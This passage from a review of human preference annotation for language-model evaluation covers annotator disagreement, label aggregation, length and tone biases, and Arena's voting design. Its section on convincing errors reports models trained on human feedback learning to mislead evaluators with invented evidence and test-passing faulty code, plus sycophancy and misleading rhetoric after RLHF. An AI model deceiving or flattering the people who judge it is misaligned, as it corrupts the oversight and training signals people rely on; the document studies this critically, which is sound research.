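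The two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Each pool has only two votes, so a split leaves no majority and the analyst must choose a rule for assigning the pool's label. Jha's main analysis avoids this by keeping only items on which each pool was unanimous.

| Dataset | Items with both pools unanimous | Pools gave different labels | Pools named opposite winners |
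|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

The 9.2% amounts to about 265 items, or 2.5% of all comparisons in MultiPref. At least one pool was split on most of the other comparisons. Jha tried several rules for breaking those splits, and the share of items with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule.

These reversals don't prove that experts and crowd workers want different things, because two identical pools would also produce them. If every annotator picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, two people from the same pool both pick it with probability 0.64 and both pick the other answer with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. When both pools' pairs are unanimous, they pick opposite answers in 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68², or about 11%, of cases, slightly more than Jha found. A good check would be to count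 reversals between mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker. MultiPref has the data for this, but Jha doesn't report the count.

The models' win rates are better evidence that the pools differ. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed the six win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point.

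#### Why the rankings stayed the same

Despite these disagreements, both pools ranked the six models in the same order on MultiPref and MT-Bench. On MultiPref, this held under four of the five rules for handling split pools. The fifth rule, which favoured answer A over a tie and a tie over answer B, moved four of the six models. Jha attributes this to a quirk of the dataset, in which annotators chose B 1.78 times as often as A. The evidence is that the reverse rule, which favoured B over a tie and a tie over A, moved none of the models.

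Jha argues that the stable ranking mostly reflects how far apart the models were. Two neighbours on a leaderboard swap places if changing the pool shifts one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. The standard deviation of this relative shift is 2.6 points, about √2 times that of a single model's shift. One pair in the MultiPref ranking was only 0.8 points apart and so had a 38% chance of swapping.

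The six models' win rates span about 20 points. If the models were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 4.0 points apart, or about 1.5 standard deviations, and each neighbouring pair would have roughly a 6.3% chance of swapping. The chance that none of the five pairs swaps would then be 0.937⁵, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that at least one pair does.

With ten models in the same range, the gaps between neighboring models shrink to 2.2 points, and each neighboring pair's chance of swapping rises to just under 20%. The chance that all nine pairs keep their order is about 14%, so the chance of at least one swap is about 86%. With 20 models, it is 99.97%.

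Jha supports this extrapolation by noting that resampling the actual data also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time. That match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the formula, because the actual models were not evenly spaced. For their gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, the same formula gives a chance of about 60%. The calculation also assumes that shifts are independent between models and follow a normal distribution, which Jha acknowledges is hard to check with six models.

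Closely spaced models are easier to reorder, but a single swap between neighbours is a minor change. On a board of 50 models, the confidence intervals are usually too wide to establish the order of neighbours anyway. The pool matters more to anyone who uses the label on each item, for example to train a reward model, because errors in individual labels aren't averaged out.

#### Which pool automatic judges side with

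Researchers often validate an automatic judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, so Jha also checked whether such judges agree more with crowd workers or with experts. Three open-weight models judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with each pair of answers presented in both orders. On items where a judge gave the same verdict both times, it agreed more often with the crowd workers' majority than with the experts'.

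| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

All three confidence intervals exclude zero. But the calculation Jha had chosen in advance as the primary one, which covers all items, gives smaller differences of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of those intervals reach zero. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half the sample was also inconclusive. The judges lean towards the crowd every time, but only slightly, and three judges from two companies are too few to show that automatic judges in general do the same.

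Other choices affected the judges much more. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items. In a test of 500 items, one judge reached the same verdict 47.2% of the time when only the format for giving it changed. Jha doesn't know why the judges lean towards the crowd. One untested possibility is that their developers trained them on preferences from crowd workers.

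### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read items on which annotators had split to find out why. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

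The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
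| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One model rejects physical discipline for pets and the other lists acceptable kinds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One model says it can't evaluate a garbled sum and the other guesses its meaning | 4% | 4% |
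| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Style of refusal | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A faulty explanation of an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Vague prompts produce disagreements that more careful reading wouldn't fix. For example, a user who asks for a database server might want a simulation to type commands into or a description of one. Annotators have to guess which, and two sensible annotators can guess differently. Clearer prompts would remove this kind of disagreement but make the test less like ordinary use, since users often write vague prompts.

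Annotators can still disagree about taste when they all understand the request. Someone choosing a necklace in a shop may want the 53-word answer, while someone who enjoys reading about jewellery may want the 356-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from such individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors like length, complexity and vague prompts influence over 75% of disagreements.

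That conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of the answers, because they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, but that difference may not have decided the vote. When three of the researchers labelled the causes of disagreement for the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Their definition of a diverging pair also excluded pairs where every preference was slight, so the taxonomy is little help in explaining disagreements over answers of nearly equal quality.

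The same person may choose differently on another day when two answers are nearly equal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first rated "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of later tests. If people match their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, two people with identical tastes should match each other no more often than that. Part of the disagreement between annotators therefore comes from each person's own inconsistency.

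Jha's results seem to count against this explanation, because the expert and crowd majorities disagreed about equally often whether the models were close in overall quality (48.1%) or far apart (51.4%). But a weak model can match a strong one on an easy question, so a large gap between models doesn't guarantee a large gap between their answers to a particular question.

Careless work is harder to measure, because an inattentive choice can look like an uncertain one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 on two occasions to the same answer, which merely repeated the prompt. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The first case looks like carelessness, but the second annotator may have had no settled opinion.

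Annotators who pass attention checks can still disagree often. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators who had passed two such checks agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, with an alpha of 0.118.

Experts can also disagree when they judge the same answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI answers about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. Alpha was −0.203 for how well the answers handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which means the experts disagreed more than chance would predict. The study attributes this to the experts' different clinical frameworks, which they each applied consistently. More careful rating would probably not make them agree.

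People can agree much more when they have a detailed standard to apply. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators used a protocol with four criteria to compare pairs of reasoning paths. All three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items, and their kappa was 0.71. The task was different, so the higher agreement can't be attributed to the protocol alone.

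### Majority labels and label distributions

Researchers disagree about what to do with split votes. The traditional approach treats each item as having one correct label and each dissenting vote as a mistake. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. Taking a vote is therefore useful for deciding whether a calculation contains an error, but it doesn't help with the necklace question, where there may be no correct length.

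*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 papers and describes a growing alternative called perspectivism. Its supporters keep individual labels because disagreement can reflect people's values, experience or reading of an ambiguous text. They also point out that a majority can outvote the only annotators who understand a difficult item.

Suppose three of five annotators prefer a short answer and two prefer a long one. The majority label is "short", the same as if all five had agreed. If 100 items split this way, always in favour of the model with shorter answers, majority labels give that model a 100% win rate, while counting individual votes gives it 60%. The majority label also doesn't record who disagreed, so nobody can later check whether the same two people always wanted more detail.

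A 3–2 majority also depends on which annotators are chosen. Of the ten possible panels of three drawn from these five, three would prefer the long answer. Even the full split is an imprecise estimate, because five votes are a small sample. A 95% interval for the share of people who prefer the short answer runs from about 15% to 95%.

#### Weighting annotators by reliability

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method between these two approaches. The method assumes that each answer has a hidden level of correctness and estimates how often each annotator gives each label to answers at each level. It then uses the votes to calculate the probability that an answer is at each level, and gives the answer partial credit instead of a single verdict.

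In a simple case, two possible verdicts are equally likely beforehand and every annotator is right 80% of the time. If the annotators vote 3–2 for the short answer, it has a 0.8 probability of being better and receives 0.8 points. Majority voting would give it 1 point, and scoring by its share of the votes would give it 0.6. If the two dissenters were right 95% of the time and the other three only 60%, the probability would fall to about 0.01, and the minority's choice would win.

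Bonagiri and colleagues describe disagreement as a signal, but their method assumes that one level is correct. It resembles Dawid and Skene's 1979 technique, which estimates annotators' reliability in the same way and then picks the most likely label. If annotators simply prefer different lengths, both methods can rate those with unusual tastes as unreliable.

The researchers tested their method by removing some annotators and checking whether the ranking changed. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of a model's rank was 0.197 with their method and 0.259 with majority voting, though both methods ranked the six models identically when all the annotators were included. On two other datasets, neither method's ranking changed. On a small medical dataset with only two annotators and 39 answers, majority voting was steadier (0.503 against 0.587).

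Bonagiri and colleagues' MT-Bench results reflect differences between the opponents each answer faced as well as disagreement between annotators. To give each answer its own label, they turned each pairwise vote into a win for one answer and a loss for the other. An answer that beat a weak opponent and lost to a strong one therefore has conflicting labels, even if every annotator agreed about both comparisons. Their figures of 16.6% unanimous agreement and 53.0% pairwise agreement include these conflicts, so they can't be compared with Zheng and colleagues' 63%.

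The paper also overstates the case against majority voting. One changed label can alter a majority ranking only if two models have nearly equal scores. This condition appears in the proof sketch, but the stated result is that majority rankings must be unstable if even one item depends on a single vote. In simulations with three labels per item, the paper's method estimated the models' scores less accurately than majority voting, although its rankings were slightly more stable. The choice between these methods makes little difference when ranking a few models with clearly different scores.

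#### Keeping the disagreement

The choice matters more when a developer trains a reward model. MultiPref's official labels are majority votes. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the individual judgments in a length-filtered version of the dataset are ties. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't solve this, because the models still predicted a single score for each answer. Models that predict a range of scores were better at telling items that split annotators from items they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

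Perspectivist methods instead try to predict how particular people or groups would label an item. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful methods estimate each annotator's habits partly from that person's own labels and partly from everyone else's, which helps when someone has labelled only a few items. Grouping people by age, gender or politics is less dependable because these traits are related to judgments of toxicity but explain little on some other tasks, and a group's average can misrepresent its members.

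Xu and Jurgens also acknowledge that disagreement in existing datasets may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as differences in perspective. They cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. A method that preserves every dissenting vote also preserves these mistakes. Asking some annotators to judge the same items again would help separate mistakes from differences in perspective, since a person should repeat their stable preferences but few random slips.

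Publishing individual votes is safer than publishing only the majority, because an analyst can't recover the votes from the majority. Jha had to exclude HelpSteer2 because its release contained only aggregated scores without annotators' identities. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in the same dataset because its creators supported them in releasing the individual annotations.

Measuring disagreement on each item well would take far more annotators per item than most preference datasets have. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many annotators per item give reliable comparisons between systems for a fixed budget. When the analysis accounted for each annotator's habits across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a chatbot safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. MultiPref has four annotators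 per item and HelpSteer2 has three to five. That can be enough to estimate how often annotators disagree across thousands of items, but not to distinguish an even split from a clear majority on any one item.

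## Controlled experiments on what sways a human judgment

Repeated annotation shows how often people disagree, but it can't easily isolate the causes, because two answers usually differ in many ways. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the length of an answer, and see whether judgments change too. A changed judgment may reflect a legitimate preference, such as preferring a recipe with numbered steps to the same recipe in one block of text, or an error, such as believing a false claim because it sounds confident. Telling the two apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judgments.

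### The format of the task

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing AI applications, repeats the common view that pairwise comparisons often produce more agreement than absolute scores because comparing is easier. Song and colleagues tested this by having professional translators judge news translations in three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, or simply choosing the better of two. The same three translators judged each translation in every format.

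| Format | Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | Agreement (alpha), English–German | Consistent marking, Chinese–English | Consistent marking, English–German | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, one at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 | 27% | 45% | Baseline |
| Errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | 68% | 79% | About 20% more |
| Choice, side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 | – | – | About 60% less |

"Consistent marking" measures how often annotators marked the same error in both translations when both contained it. Seeing the translations together greatly improved consistent marking, but improved agreement between annotators much less. Simply choosing a winner barely improved agreement.

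Side-by-side marking also changed which errors annotators found. In Chinese–English, they marked 3,027 major accuracy errors, up from 2,120, although the total number of errors fell from 13,275 to 9,779. Some of the increase came from annotators moving errors into the accuracy category, but they had previously missed many of the errors. In English–German, the number of major accuracy errors barely changed.

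The format may not explain all of these differences. The annotators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had more experience and might have remembered some of the texts.

Song and colleagues warn that simple choices can miss subtle differences in quality, but their results don't clearly support this. Simple choices showed a statistically significant difference between systems in eight of ten pairs, compared with six for each form of error marking.

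*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two judging formats by checking whether people could recover an intended order of quality. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against an expert-written checklist or compared them in pairs. The study included 51 lawyers.

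The lawyers' comparisons favoured the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and their checklist scores did so 54.2% of the time, with half credit for ties. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist 4.7 minutes. But the checklists may have been a poor match for the qualities the researchers varied. Documents at different quality levels received the same number of points on an individual checklist item about three quarters of the time.

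Relative judgments are not always more reliable than absolute ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues found that adding irrelevant features to an answer reversed about 35% of AI judges' pairwise preferences but only 9% of their absolute scores. Direct comparison may make any difference between two answers more noticeable, including differences that don't matter. People might react differently. In a small study of image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people were faster and more consistent when they compared captions than when they rated them.

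The benefit of comparison may come from seeing the alternatives rather than from having to pick a winner. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) cites a 2018 experiment in which annotators agreed most when they saw several answers together but scored each one separately. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that side-by-side error marking produced more agreement than a simple choice. They suspect that showing more than two translations at once would overload annotators, but they didn't test this.

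### Length and layout

In Yang and colleagues' study, the document with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer document would have chosen the intended winner more often than the lawyers did. To test how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers redo 300 comparisons after Claude rewrote each lower-quality document, making it longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. The excellent documents' win rate dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%.

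Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then:

win rate before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

win rate after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. An excellent document would therefore beat a lower-quality one of the same length about 57% of the time. Length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent documents' original lead over 50%, but with only 12 lawyers, the plausible range for that share is 44% to 94%.

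The lawyers may have had good reason to choose longer documents. A longer legal analysis may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and Claude may have added useful material when it rewrote the documents. A test that lengthened documents only by repeating what they already said would separate a preference for thoroughness from a preference for length.

Studies of existing preference data find weaker or less regular effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer on average. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language answers, annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses a French voting platform, points out that longer answers may also be more complete. This is a problem for platforms that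 statistically correct their scores for style.

A preference for length can be more worrying in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but tended to get lower ratings on safety-critical qualities. Picking the preferred answer would therefore be a poor way to pick the safe one, although these data can't show that length caused the preference.

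The evidence on layout is thinner. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had two annotators compare 30 pairs of answers in which one answer used headings, bullet points and bold type. The annotators preferred the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, but 60 verdicts are too few to rule out that they had no preference. Four of five AI judges favoured formatting by 17 to 40 percentage points more than the annotators did. The paper calls this excess a bias because human readers don't share it, but two people are weak evidence of what human readers want. Clearer layout also benefits readers if it helps them find a step or compare options, and it causes errors in judgment only if it makes the content seem more accurate than it is.

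### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues first examined how much factual errors affect people's opinion of an answer. One group of crowd workers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group marked the errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The crowd workers marking errors were also swayed by their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These irrelevant answers should be no more likely to contain false statements, but the workers marked them as factually wrong more often.

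The researchers then varied tone by giving the models hidden instructions to be either authoritative, assertive and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without a tone instruction, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language didn't noticeably change the crowd workers' estimates of factual errors.

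This is better evidence of error than a preference vote, because the crowd workers were answering a factual question. But it depends on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. The hidden instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The main analysis excludes refusals, but the remaining answers still differed in content. A cleaner experiment would state the same claims confidently in one version and tentatively in another.

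Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but some of that preference may be reasonable. A user who asks for a simple recipe, such as one for sloe gin, may be annoyed by an answer full of doubt. Confidence is harmful when it persuades people to accept a false claim, or when developers train models to sound equally sure of everything.

### Flattery

Flattery can mean politeness, praise or agreement with what a user already believes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which answer people chose.

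Agreement has a clearer effect on human judgments. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training models to satisfy these preferences sometimes made the models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o.

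An experiment on flattery needs questions with known answers and users who start with false beliefs, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and matters of taste may have no right answer. A judge who chooses the answer that repeats the false belief has made an error, but a judge who prefers a polite correction to a rude one has not.

### Whether people know why they chose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment which suggests that people can't accurately report the reasons for their judgments. If so, researchers can't simply ask them whether length or tone had an influence. In the experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist.

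Wu ran a related test on 50 people who compared AI answers. After each choice, Wu showed them the selected answer on a new page and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

One participant chose an answer that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer for giving "specific and accurate information". Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, or comments too vague to fit either answer.

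The experiment doesn't establish Wu's claim that undetected swaps like these would corrupt training data, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, and ordinary annotation software doesn't switch people's answers. The justification page also showed only one unfamiliar text, so some participants may have forgotten which answer they had picked. The experiment does show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that someone chose carefully. Asking the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study why they disagreed might therefore not have revealed the causes.

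### Time, expertise and convincing errors

Even careful people may miss an error if they have little time or the answer is persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model to win human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The researchers compared models before and after this training on questions about long stories and articles, and on programming problems.

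For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

One reading model learned from judgments of similar arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. The programming model had the simpler goal of passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this goal to imitate the students, who in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

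Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers much more often:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

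After the model was trained on judgments of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of its reading answers, which is worse than chance. They seemed to try just as hard as with the untrained model. They used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained models made mistakes that were harder to spot. The reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed all of a student's tests but failed others. These are errors rather than preferences because each task had an independently established correct answer.

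Access to a source didn't protect the evaluators from being misled. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), perhaps 3,700 words, so reading one in three minutes would mean reading over 1,200 words a minute. Most people could only search the passage for support, and a model could supply a misleading quotation for them to find. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so their results don't show how much extra time or expertise would help.

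#### What later work found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined Wen and colleagues' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the training. The software cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer had enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models didn't see the passages. So the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how convincing its argument sounded.

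They repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena preferences with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy barely improved, so access to the full passage made a large difference. For programming, the software had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

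Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted persuasive wrong answers still stands. Their work instead undermines the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces such answers. They don't dispute the general risk, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives another example of it. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but on the Marketplace benchmark the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

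There is less experimental evidence on expertise. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers at every level of experience recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by scoring them, but comparing helped the most senior lawyers least. Hosking and colleagues found more errors than their crowd workers did, but they differed from those workers in care and motivation as well as knowledge. To isolate expertise, researchers would need to give experts and non-experts the same answers, time and sources.

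### Annotators who use AI

Annotators can get help from AI that researchers provide or from a chatbot they use on their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of AI suggestions with 410 crowd workers. The workers labeled the themes in quotations from community discussions, such as the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and others worked unaided.

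Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators on each quotation applied about 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority applied 81–87% of them, and the share applied by all five rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

The suggestions didn't save time, perhaps partly because workers also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Workers reported more confidence in their answers and didn't fail attention checks more often than before.

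The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured accuracy. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against unaided human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Some of those suggestions may have been good ones that the unaided workers missed. But the suggestions also influenced the labels used to score GPT-4, so the higher score can't show that it had become more accurate. Agreement between annotators also becomes less informative, because five people who follow the same suggestion don't provide five independent opinions.

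Choosing the better of two answers is a different task, but annotators may be open to influence there too. In Zheng and colleagues' study, some were willing to change their choice after seeing GPT-4's judgment.

Secret use of AI is harder to measure. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers rely on AI models to produce text. Instructions and technical barriers, such as blocking copy and paste, reduce this but don't eliminate it. The estimate doesn't cover workers who let AI choose between two answers, which could be harder to detect because a click leaves no text to examine.

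Suppose an automatic judge agrees with people's own choices 65% of the time and with the verdicts of a similar model 95% of the time. If a third of annotators secretly copied that model's verdicts, the judge's measured agreement with the "human" labels would be 75% (two thirds of 65% plus one third of 95%), ten points higher than its agreement with people's own choices.

### From experiments to ordinary use

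Annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions. The person who asked knows what they wanted and can ask a follow-up question, try the recipe or run the code in a real project, which may help them notice errors that annotators miss. But Wen and colleagues paid people to look for errors, while an ordinary user may accept the first answer that sounds right. Flattery could also influence users more, because the beliefs that a model praises are their own.

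The size of an effect in an experiment also doesn't show how much it changes a public ranking. If two models write the longer answer equally often, a preference for length helps both equally. But suppose the models are equally good and model A writes the longer answer 80% of the time. If the longer answer gains the 13.3 percentage points that Yang and colleagues estimated, A gains 13.3 points in 80% of comparisons and loses 13.3 in the other 20%, for a net gain of 8 points. It would win 58% of votes, a lead of about 56 points on the Elo scale. The effect could be much smaller for everyday questions than for legal documents, and only records of ordinary votes can show how often answers differ in length this way.

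## What live voting platforms record, and whose preferences they represent

The best-known live voting platform opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took the name Arena in January 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

### From a prompt to a published score

In Arena's Battle Mode, a user enters a prompt and two anonymous models answer it. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the user can ask both models follow-up questions before voting for either answer, a tie, or "both bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, and one person can vote as often as they like.

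Arena chooses which models each voter sees. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires every pair to include at least one publicly available model. The other may be an unreleased model that its developer is testing under a codename. Public models are usually equally likely to be chosen, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often and relies on reweighting to correct the scores for this.

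The baker's vote then has to pass several filters. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions filters for answers that give away a model's identity and for poor-quality data. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The remaining votes go into the Bradley-Terry fit, and a model joins the public leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If a model has 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, turning one loss into a win raises its score by only about 0.7 points.

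On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 points ahead of second place and 34 ahead of fifteenth. Given those gaps, voters would be expected to prefer its answer to the second-place model's 51% of the time and to the fifteenth-place model's 55% of the time.

### What the design gains and loses

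In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena wrote that it combines anonymous battles, changing prompts and a changing set of users to reduce bias and reflect real use. Hiding the models' names stops voters from simply rewarding a brand they like. New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't train a model on the exact questions it will face, as they can with a fixed test. Users who write their own prompts also know things an annotator would have to guess, such as whether a one-word answer would do.

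Nobody chose the voters to represent a wider population. Arena describes them as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but this description doesn't give the size of each group, which a pollster would need. People select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and again by voting. There are about eight or nine conversations for every vote, although many of them take place in modes without voting.

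Arena has partly addressed the second kind of selection. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, which brings in votes from people who came to get something done rather than to vote. These votes began to count in May. The prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding, so the change also altered what the leaderboard measures. Arena found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the person had been talking to. It now estimates both effects in the Bradley-Terry fit and removes them from the scores.

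A bigger limitation is that each item normally has only one voter. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page, which catalogues 128,287 Arena comparisons, different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. Arena's votes therefore can't show how often people agree about the same answers. The public data also omit voters' identities, so outside researchers can't check whether the same person votes consistently.

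Arena's video leaderboard used to be an exception because users could vote, in a shared Discord chat, on videos made from other people's prompts. When Arena moved video voting to its own site, it let only the person who wrote the prompt vote. That person knows best what the video should look like, but the change removed a chance to see how often viewers agree.

### Votes that cancel out

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra and colleagues argue that a single ranking hides large differences between groups of voters. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They claim that most decisive votes cancel out. If 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, 80 of the 100 votes cancel, leaving 20 for A. The share of cancelled votes is nearly two thirds in the paper's abstract but 72.28% in the body.

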